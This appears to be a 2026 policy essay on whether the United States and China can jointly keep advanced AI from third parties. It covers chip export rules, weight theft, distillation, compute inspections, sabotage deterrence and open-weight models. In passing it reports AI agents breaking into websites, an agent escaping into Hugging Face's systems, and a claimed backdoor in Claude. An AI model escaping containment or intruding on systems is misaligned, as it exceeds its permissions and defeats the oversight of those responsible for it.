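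Then China turned most of the chips away. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in the first H200s only in August 2026, and that most of those the buyers had licences for had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each, according to Reuters figures cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping this generation of chips to China, but didn't say why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter.

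Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, used Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. The Commerce Department has been investigating it since 2024 over possible export violations, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

The rule of November 2026, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), was a response to this kind of business. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 H200s. Data centres that share work count as one, and the rule still applies if the company rents through an intermediary. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived needs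 permission too, and one that already has such customers must get a licence within 90 days. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments every month.

Enforcement depends heavily on data centres knowing who their customers are, but a Chinese company could rent through a front company whose ownership is hard to trace. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, like those that choose videos or products for each user. The same chips can train other models, so someone has to check how they are being used.

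A company could also stay below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, one of the best open-weight models of late 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. A company with 750 comparable chips could do the same training in about five months. V3 is well behind the best models of 2026, so the threshold can still slow a company that wants to train a frontier model. It will do much less to stop anyone from matching the models of two years ago or running a model that already exists.

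### Stolen weights

Stolen model weights are easy to move. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could send them abroad in a little over two hours.

Nuclear accountants can look for missing plutonium because a thief has to take it away. Someone who copies the file containing an AI model's weights leaves the original where it was, so the developer may never find out. Stolen plutonium is also enough for only a limited number of bombs, while someone who has copied the weights can copy them again and pass them on to any number of others.

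Developers can make theft slower and easier to notice. If the computers that hold the weights can send out only one megabit per second, stealing the same file takes three months. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. Developers can also restrict how many employees have access to the weights, and split or encrypt the file. These measures should stop most criminals, but a government with good hackers or an agent on the staff is much harder to stop.

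Model weights can leak easily. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks a copy was on public file-sharing sites. The best-known prosecution for AI espionage concerns hardware secrets, not weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking files about the company's chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies.

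The November rule formally repeals a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that was never enforced. The repeal probably matters little for espionage, because people who steal weights don't apply for export licences. But it means that the United States relies mainly on developers' own security to keep weights from foreign governments.

Chip controls can limit how widely a rival uses a stolen model, though they can't prevent the theft itself. A criminal group that stole a frontier model would still need expensive hardware to run it, and a government that wanted millions of people or agents to use it would need far more.

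### Distillation and withdrawn access

When a developer sells access to a model, a competitor can copy some of the model's ability by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The answers are especially useful when they include the steps by which the model solved the problem. The competitor still needs chips and a fairly good model to start with, but it avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the original.

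Distillation takes many thousands of questions, but it is hard to detect because most of them look ordinary. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest business customers would exceed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying that its competitors copied it, and it favours strict chip controls. Even if the numbers are right, nobody outside the three developers knows how much Claude's answers improved their models.

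Developers can try to prevent distillation by hiding the model's reasoning, limiting the number of requests or looking for accounts that behave alike, but each measure makes the product a little worse for paying customers. Refusing dangerous requests doesn't prevent distillation, because a competitor can use the answers to harmless questions to teach its own model general skill in programming or biology, without the refusals.

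A stricter method is to stop serving certain people altogether. In June 2026 foreign nationals briefly lost access to Anthropic models. A developer can impose or lift such a suspension much faster than a government can issue an export rule, but the suspension can't recover the answers people already have. Nationality is also a poor guide to intentions, since a ban on foreigners covers British hospitals and Japanese banks as well as Chinese laboratories. It takes away a tool that honest foreign engineers need for work, and a determined user can get around it by borrowing an American's account.

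If the United States used this power often, foreign customers would have good reason to switch to open-weight models, which nobody can turn off.

### Four months behind

An open-weight release makes the other barriers irrelevant for that model, because nobody needs to steal it, distil it or ask permission to use it. The leading state can discourage its own companies from publishing their best models, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to keep such models from being released.

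Two estimates suggest that withholding a frontier model keeps its abilities from everyone else for less than a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. Both estimates describe models' measured performance, but a criminal group may need more time to put a new model to use, or may find an older one good enough.

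This delay is very short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and most countries still don't have one. But a few months can help if defenders get the new model first and know how to use it. Banks, for example, could start fixing the flaws that Mythos exposed before most criminals had a model as good at finding them.

Suppose that each month owners repair a fifth of the computers that are still vulnerable. After four months 41 percent would remain vulnerable, and after seven months 21 percent, so the extra three months would roughly halve the number of easy targets. If owners repaired only a twentieth each month, 81 percent would remain vulnerable after four months and 70 percent after seven, so the delay would achieve much less. Large banks can repair software quickly, but a small hospital or water company may take years, and some old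 equipment never gets an update.

Biological defences take longer still. A government could not build new vaccine factories or start supervising every laboratory in four months. It could require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their customers, but only if it had prepared the rule beforehand.

A leader also has to renew the delay with each model. Withholding every new frontier model keeps the newest abilities scarce for as long as the gap lasts, but each ability still becomes freely available a few months later. Withholding models makes most sense as a way to gain warning time. It cannot keep most countries from ever having an ability, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to do with nuclear weapons.

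In a race between governments, a state whose models are four months ahead could be much further ahead in using them if it has far more chips. This is one reason American officials care about computing power even though Chinese models are close behind.

### Sell or deny?

Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, argue that selling chips to China helps American security. They say that Chinese companies that build their products on American chips and software will find it costly to switch, which gives the United States some influence over them. They also argue that the sales pay for research and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended controlled sales of the H200, saying they would "strengthen the American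 technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

Supporters of denial reply that China's shortage of computing power is one of the few lasting American advantages. More chips would let Chinese developers train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. The United States also couldn't take the chips back if it later changed its policy.

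Both sides can be partly right, because denial hurts China at first and may help its chip industry later. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of new computing power a year and can get 40 from Chinese chipmakers. If the United States sells them the other 60, Chinese production grows by 15 percent a year and reaches 100 in about seven years. If it refuses, Chinese companies have to buy at home, so production grows by 40 percent a year and reaches 100 in about three. Denial leaves China short of computing power for about three years, and the United States then loses about four years of sales and influence.

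Whether this is a good exchange depends largely on when AI will matter most. Someone who expects decisive advances within three years will choose denial, while someone who expects AI to strengthen economies gradually over decades has more reason to sell. People also disagree about the growth rates, which nobody can observe directly. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the controls began in 2022, so some of its later progress would have happened anyway.

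China's refusal of the H200 counts against the argument from dependence. Influence over a buyer lasts only if the buyer doesn't protect itself, and Beijing was willing to leave its companies short of chips to avoid relying on the United States. James reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over the domestic market by the time the first H200s arrived. Supporters of sales can answer that years of American controls had made Beijing wary. If so, the offer came too late, and a more generous one now might not change much.

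Beijing's refusal doesn't prove that denial works either. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. Beijing may let more in later if its own manufacturers can't keep up. For now, the United States has compromised by licensing chips two generations behind Nvidia's best, refusing to license newer ones and restricting rentals abroad. This limits what China can buy but still gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to catch up.

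Withholding chips from China may cost American companies less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. The investment bank Jefferies thought that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that the rule would not affect Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for more chips than the company could supply. If supply catches up with demand, refusing Chinese customers will cost American companies more.

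### Checking large computing sites

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, the computing power used to train large models would probably be the most practical thing to check. A frontier model needs many thousands of chips, which use as much electricity as a town and need elaborate cooling. Satellite images can show the large building that houses them, and utility records can show how much power it draws.

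It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the owner for a record of the training that produced them. They could then repeat small parts of the training to check the record. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could build a secret data centre with unregistered ones. Some of the bills before the US Congress would have the Commerce Department track exported chips, though their purpose is to catch smugglers.

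A fingerprint can confirm a record without containing the weights, much as the missile sensor of 1987 identified banned missiles without revealing the others. But repeating the training requires access to some of the data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors could repeat it on a computer inside the site that outputs only a yes or no. Both governments would have to trust that computer, and each would expect the other to try to tamper with it.

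Each side would also learn from inspections where the other's most important data centres were and how to damage them. Sharing this with a rival is risky, since some American strategists propose sabotaging other countries' AI projects. The added danger might be modest for the many large sites that satellites already reveal, but it would be greater for military sites and for details such as backup power.

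Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could reduce this kind of danger by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both states would have to believe that the monitor was honest and that their rival's spies had not infiltrated it. After what happened in Iraq, China would have reason to doubt this about any body with American staff. The United States might be just as suspicious of Chinese inspectors in its data centres.

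Even perfect inspections of large sites would miss a good deal:

- Small sites could escape notice. About 750 chips draw roughly a megawatt, which is easy to hide among ordinary commercial buildings.
- Distillation and further training of an existing model take much less computing power than training one from the beginning.
- Better methods reduce what a developer needs. If the computing power required for a certain ability halves every year, an ability that takes eight times the permitted amount today will fit under the limit in three years.
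- A model that its developer trained legally can still help with a cyberattack, and a stolen or downloaded one needs no large training site at all.

Checks on computing power are therefore better suited to slowing development of the most powerful new models than to keeping existing abilities from criminals. They would also work best among a few states with large data centres, which have the most computing power to inspect and would lose the most if an agreement failed.

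Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how they use technologies in the dead zone, instead of which ones they possess. For example, the United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, and neither would have to open its data centres to inspectors. But the victim would discover a violation only after the damage was done, and might have trouble proving that the other government was responsible.

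## Can a state hold back its main rival and still win its help against others?

The superpowers agreed on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty only after both had large arsenals. The United States now wants China's help against criminals and terrorists while still trying to keep China behind in AI. China therefore has to consider whether any rule it accepts to restrict third parties would also help the United States stay ahead.

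During the Cold War, the United States restricted the Soviet Union's access to technology and still won its help in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. From 1949, Washington and its allies ran joint export controls, known as CoCom, that kept advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet Union. Moscow resented the controls but still supported strict nuclear export rules and warned the Americans about South Africa's test site. The two policies hardly affected each other, because denying American computers to Soviet factories made no difference to whether South Africa got a bomb.

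In AI, the same chips and models matter both for holding back a rival and for keeping AI from others, such as terrorists. If China stopped publishing its best models, terrorists would have fewer to download, but American companies would also face less competition.

China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, when the Baruch Plan would have required Moscow to give up a bomb it had not yet built. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks this makes talks harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He was speaking on a panel reported by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. But China's strength also makes its help worth having, because a country without advanced models could not leak them or give them away.

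### Deterring a rival with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to pursue both aims. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, when the paper came out. Under their strategy, the great powers compete over AI, deter one another from using it to seize dominance, and keep it from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

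To keep AI from rogue actors, governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and encourage companies to block malicious users. Each rival could do most of this at home, for its own safety, without trusting the other. Open-weight models are the exception, because a country's own security measures cannot protect it from a model that another country publishes.

The deterrence part is more unusual. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat, because a state that controlled one could dominate the others and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking into it to spoil the training or, in the extreme, by bombing the data centre. A state that expected sabotage would not try to build a superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,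 or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

If they are right, China could cooperate with less risk while it is behind. It could tolerate an American lead if it were confident of stopping the Americans before the lead became decisive.

But China would have to know what the Americans were building. Barnett and Scher think that rivals can probably see each other's projects now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change. They also point out that, for deterrence to work, an AI company's security must be good enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for a rival government to follow its progress and interfere. A company that improved its security to prevent proliferation might therefore make deterrence less reliable.

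This conflict is limited, because a rival doesn't need a model's weights to cut off a data centre's electricity. But it would need much better information to tell whether a training run was a bid for military dominance or ordinary commercial work.

It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI models improve in steps. If each new model were 10 percent more capable than the last, no single release would look like a bid for dominance. After eight releases, though, the models would be more than twice as capable. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that setting thresholds for an attack is difficult and has no purely technical solution. They also say that several corporate projects to build superintelligence are already under way. No government is known to have attacked one to stop it, so governments either think these projects are far from succeeding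 or are less willing to use sabotage than the theory assumes.

Most preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have been against countries much weaker than the attacker. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. In the 1960s the United States explored the idea of attacking China's programme, an episode that *Superintelligence Strategy* cites as a precedent, but it never attacked. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be far more dangerous than any of these, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

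Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage, but they rate the risk of misuse by terrorists as low and say the arrangement would slow AI without much cooperation. So the threat of sabotage might serve non-proliferation well but make the rivalry more dangerous.

### When holding a rival back makes war more likely

Andrew Coe, who developed the collusion model with Vaynman, has also studied preventive war with the political scientist Muhammet Bas. Their paper *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) examines when the spread of a new weapon leads to fighting. If only one side has the weapon, war is more likely when the shift in power from the other side getting it would be large, likely and lasting. If neither has it, war is more likely when one side stands to gain much more than the other, and when both expect that whoever gets the weapon first will start a war.

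Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence, so the second case is closer to their situation. Suppose both countries thought they had an equal chance of getting it first. Each would fear losing the race, but could also hope to win it if it avoided war. Chip controls are meant to reduce China's chance. If they worked, China would have less to hope for from peace and more reason to use force while it still could. Holding back the main rival might therefore increase the danger that deterrence is supposed to reduce.

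The danger is smaller if the advantage would not last. If China could match any American model within a few months, it would have little reason to start a war over one. A rival would become desperate if the leader succeeded in preserving its lead.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe consider a state trying to build a bomb while another watches with imperfect intelligence. The watching state has little reason to attack while the programme seems far from success, so the danger of war rises as the programme appears to near completion. Poor intelligence can lead the watching state to attack a programme that was not close, or let its rival finish a bomb unnoticed.

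An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in AI. Suppose that over the years a government watches 200 large AI projects abroad, ten of which are secret bids for dominance. Its spies raise the alarm about nine of those ten, but also about 19 of the 190 ordinary projects. Only nine of the 28 alarms, or 32 percent, are correct.

Suppose also that a successful bid would do the watching government 100 units of harm, and that an attack would do it 20 units of harm and have an 80 percent chance of stopping a real bid. An attack is then worthwhile if the chance that the bid is real exceeds 25 percent. The government would attack all 28 projects, and 19 of those attacks would be mistakes, even though its spies correctly judged 90 percent of the projects they assessed.

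If retaliation raised the government's loss from an attack to 40, the government would attack only when it was more than 50 percent sure that a bid was real. It would then ignore all 28 alarms, and the nine real bids would go ahead. A threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when a state would lose little by attacking, but that state would also attack by mistake more often. Better information would help in both cases, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend transparency into data centres.

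### Spending a lead on caution

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines the two aims differently. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he argued that the United States should deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies to slow them down for a few years, so that democracies could build powerful AI more carefully and still get there first. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies coordinate the pace of progress, and then seeking worldwide cooperation. ThePrint reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for pacing the frontier.

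Amodei's argument depends on how long the American lead is. If the United States worked at half speed for a year while China continued at full speed, a 12-month lead would shrink to six months, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit.

Trump claimed in September that the American lead was at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half. Epoch AI's estimate of about four months is for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Both figures could be right if American companies are further ahead in chips and unreleased models than in the models the public can test. But a government that planned a long slowdown based on Trump's figure would take a considerable risk.

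American companies could also use up the lead by racing one another. OpenAI gains nothing from Anthropic's caution if a third American company goes faster, so a lead over China makes AI safer only if someone coordinates the American companies. Trump has shown little interest in coordinating them. He told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

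China might welcome a slower American race, since it would reduce the risk of an accident that harmed both countries. It would be less pleased if its own shortage of chips made the slowdown possible. Under Amodei's plan, China would have to accept second place and cooperate later, when it would have less to bargain with. Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls gives Beijing another reason to doubt his motives.

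### What China objects to, and what it offers

Chinese officials present American efforts to keep AI from others as an attempt at monopoly. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran. When Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards and AI hegemonism.

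*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how that quarrel started. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones, and people in Washington debated whether Chinese companies had copied American models. China said it had found a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba, another Chinese company, barred its employees from using Claude.

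Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks that preventing misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The concern in another text from the center is that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that once belonged to advanced state laboratories, which would benefit neither country.

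Xiao suggests that the two governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. They could also make their systems for labelling AI-generated material compatible and work together against fraud. Agencies in each country could name emergency contacts, who would warn each other about serious AI accidents and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

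Most of these measures would limit what people do with AI or help governments respond to accidents, but would do little to stop a third party from getting a model. That is convenient for China, which would not have to restrict its open-weight companies, but such measures are also easier to agree on.

Xiao also blames both governments for their poor relations. Washington asks to discuss shared risks while it treats Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing has not publicly explained what it wants from the talks. Xiao recommends that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

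Some of China's worries concern the United States itself. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models strictly enough. The question is reasonable, given that OpenAI's agents broke into several websites in 2026. But rules on American developers would also slow the United States down while it leads in AI, and Trump has accused China of wanting to slow it down.

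The two governments may also mean different things by misuse. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so Chinese officials might count a dissident's use of AI as misuse, a definition the United States could not accept. They could also disagree about the "pariah states" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. China has little reason to help a criminal gang, but it has ties with North Korea and Iran. An agreement against terrorists and criminals is therefore more likely than one against hostile governments.

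### What the governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly, partly because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade disputes (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides chose different people because China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

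In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when preparations began for new talks in 2026.

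After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This is the clearest statement of a plan to deny AI to third parties, but it is Bessent's account. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

The agreement that followed in September was more modest. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), describes both measures in nearly the same words. Neither description mentions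 keeping models from anyone.

Even the name caused some confusion. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Chinese text calls it AI, and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further than his ministry's list. In The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), he says the leaders also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The Chinese record of the meeting is slightly weaker, because it says the two countries "can" do this, which could be a hope as easily as a promise.

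Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually help keep dangerous models from third parties, because a company that finds a dangerous ability before release can withhold the model.

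| Measure | Whose account | What it would do about third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol to keep models from non-state actors (May) | American | Deny them models, if the governments write and enforce it |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Both | Nothing directly |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both | Let one government tell the other about an incident |
| Joint prevention of misuse (September) | Chinese | Unclear |
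| Exchange of testing methods (November) | American | Help developers recognise models they should not release |

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States issued its rule on renting advanced chips abroad. Xiao had warned against such timing. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi told Trump that the countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so it had reason to stress how well the meeting went. Still, China did not call off the talks over the new restriction on its access to chips.

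The American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised dialogue on preventing proliferation, but of nuclear weapons rather than AI (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said the United States and China could create safeguards for superintelligence together, and added that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

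### What a warning channel can do

Lonergan calls the September measures confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental conflict. She does not consider them arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement and leave both countries free to develop AI as they like. They also don't count as non-proliferation, since they don't prevent anyone from getting a model.

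A warning could still be valuable. If an American AI agent got out of control and shut down a Chinese hospital, China might think the United States had attacked it, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But the message would help only if the US government knew what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the announcement left this unclear.

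The same channel could one day help both states deny AI to others. China could warn the United States that a criminal group had stolen a frontier model, much as the Soviet Union reported South Africa's nuclear test site in 1977, and both could then try to stop the group. They would need to agree on what to do next, and each would have to accept that a warning might reveal how its intelligence services had learned of the theft.

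MacCarthy and Schonander would keep expectations low. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know, while each country sets its own policy. They would leave chip controls, open-weight policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. McGuire would ask for more, including some limits on Chinese AI and modest limits on American AI. He also thinks the United States could tighten its chip controls without ruling out cooperation on safety.

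Leaving out the hardest subjects should make the talks more likely to survive, but it also excludes most of what the two governments could do to keep AI from third parties. The superpowers could not agree on their treaty until the United States gave up the planned NATO fleet. If Washington and Beijing never discuss what each would have to give up, they may talk for a long time without preventing much proliferation.

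### Would China stop publishing its best models?

Open-weight models are the hardest case for American policy, because Washington cannot restrict Chinese ones by itself. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, AI governance researchers writing in The Wire China, think these models are also a promising subject for cooperation with China. They propose a joint group of experts that would share concerns and might later write common standards for high-risk models.

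Their main argument is that such standards would be easy to check. Inspecting a closed model requires its owner's permission and might reveal secrets, but an open-weight model has already been published. American and Chinese researchers could test each other's open-weight models on their own computers. The US government has tested models from DeepSeek, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

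This largely avoids the problem of inspections that reveal too much. But the check happens only after the model is out, which is too late if the model fails. If China broke a promise, the United States would soon know, but so would criminals who had downloaded the model. To prevent that, each country would have to test models before release and trust the other to do the same. Checks after release would show over time whether that trust was justified.

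A strict rule would also burden the two countries very differently. China's companies publish most of their models, which helps them win users around the world. Loke and Casper add that Chinese officials value open-weight models because they weaken the effect of American chip controls. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still let them run its model on their own hardware. The United States officially encourages open-weight models too, and Google and OpenAI have published some, but the leading American companies earn most of their AI revenue from closed ones.

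Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse of open-weight models does 8 units of harm each to China and its main rival. If China alone stopped publishing dangerous models, it would avoid only 4 units of that harm, because other countries' models would still be available. If both countries stopped, each would avoid 7. China would lose users and influence worth 6 units by stopping. It would therefore refuse to stop alone, but would gain 1 unit from an agreement that both stop.

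The United States would gain much more than China. Suppose it lost only 2 by stopping, and its closed-model companies gained 3 by picking up China's former customers. The total U.S. gain would be 8, compared with 1 for China. A Chinese government that worried about relative gains might refuse for that reason alone.

Chip controls would make the agreement even harder to reach. If they raised the value of publishing from 6 to 9, China would lose 2 by agreeing to stop. The United States could offset this with a concession worth 3 to China, such as access to more chips. If the United States also lost 3 by making the concession, it would still gain 5 overall. But more chips would help China catch up, so a government that cared greatly about its lead might count the loss as much larger. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a trade of chips for open-weight restrictions, and think China would see pressure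 on its open models as a hidden attempt to hold it back.

American behaviour gives China some grounds for suspicion. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore has to worry about hackers with models like Mythos but cannot use Mythos to protect itself. This gives it more reason to fear proliferation, but also to value strong models of its own.

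Other countries would lose too, because companies and universities that cannot afford American services rely on free models, and many prefer Chinese ones. Loke and Casper report that 41 percent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for open models, come from Chinese companies. Open models can also help defend computer systems. According to Xiao, when an OpenAI agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain it.

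Both countries would give up much less under a narrower rule. They could let their companies go on publishing most models, but require them to remove or withhold dangerous biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study that Casper co-wrote, found that a model trained without such material was much harder to retrain for biological misuse. China would lose few customers by agreeing to this, because hardly any legitimate users need help weaponising a virus. Harmful cyber abilities are harder to separate from useful ones, because a model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding ways to attack it.

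The two governments could agree that Chinese companies would wait a few months before publishing any model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. In return, the United States could tell China about flaws that American models had found in widely used software. This would give China some of the protection it now lacks, while teaching it very little about how to build such models. But intelligence agencies on both sides use undisclosed flaws for spying, so each government would be tempted to keep the most useful ones to itself.

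Even then, the two countries would not control every developer. Mistral, a French company, also publishes open-weight models, and companies in other countries may soon be able to do the same. If American and Chinese companies withheld such models while Mistral did not, they would lose customers to it, and criminals could still download its models. The United States and China would have to persuade France and others to accept a rule that the two leading AI powers had written between themselves.
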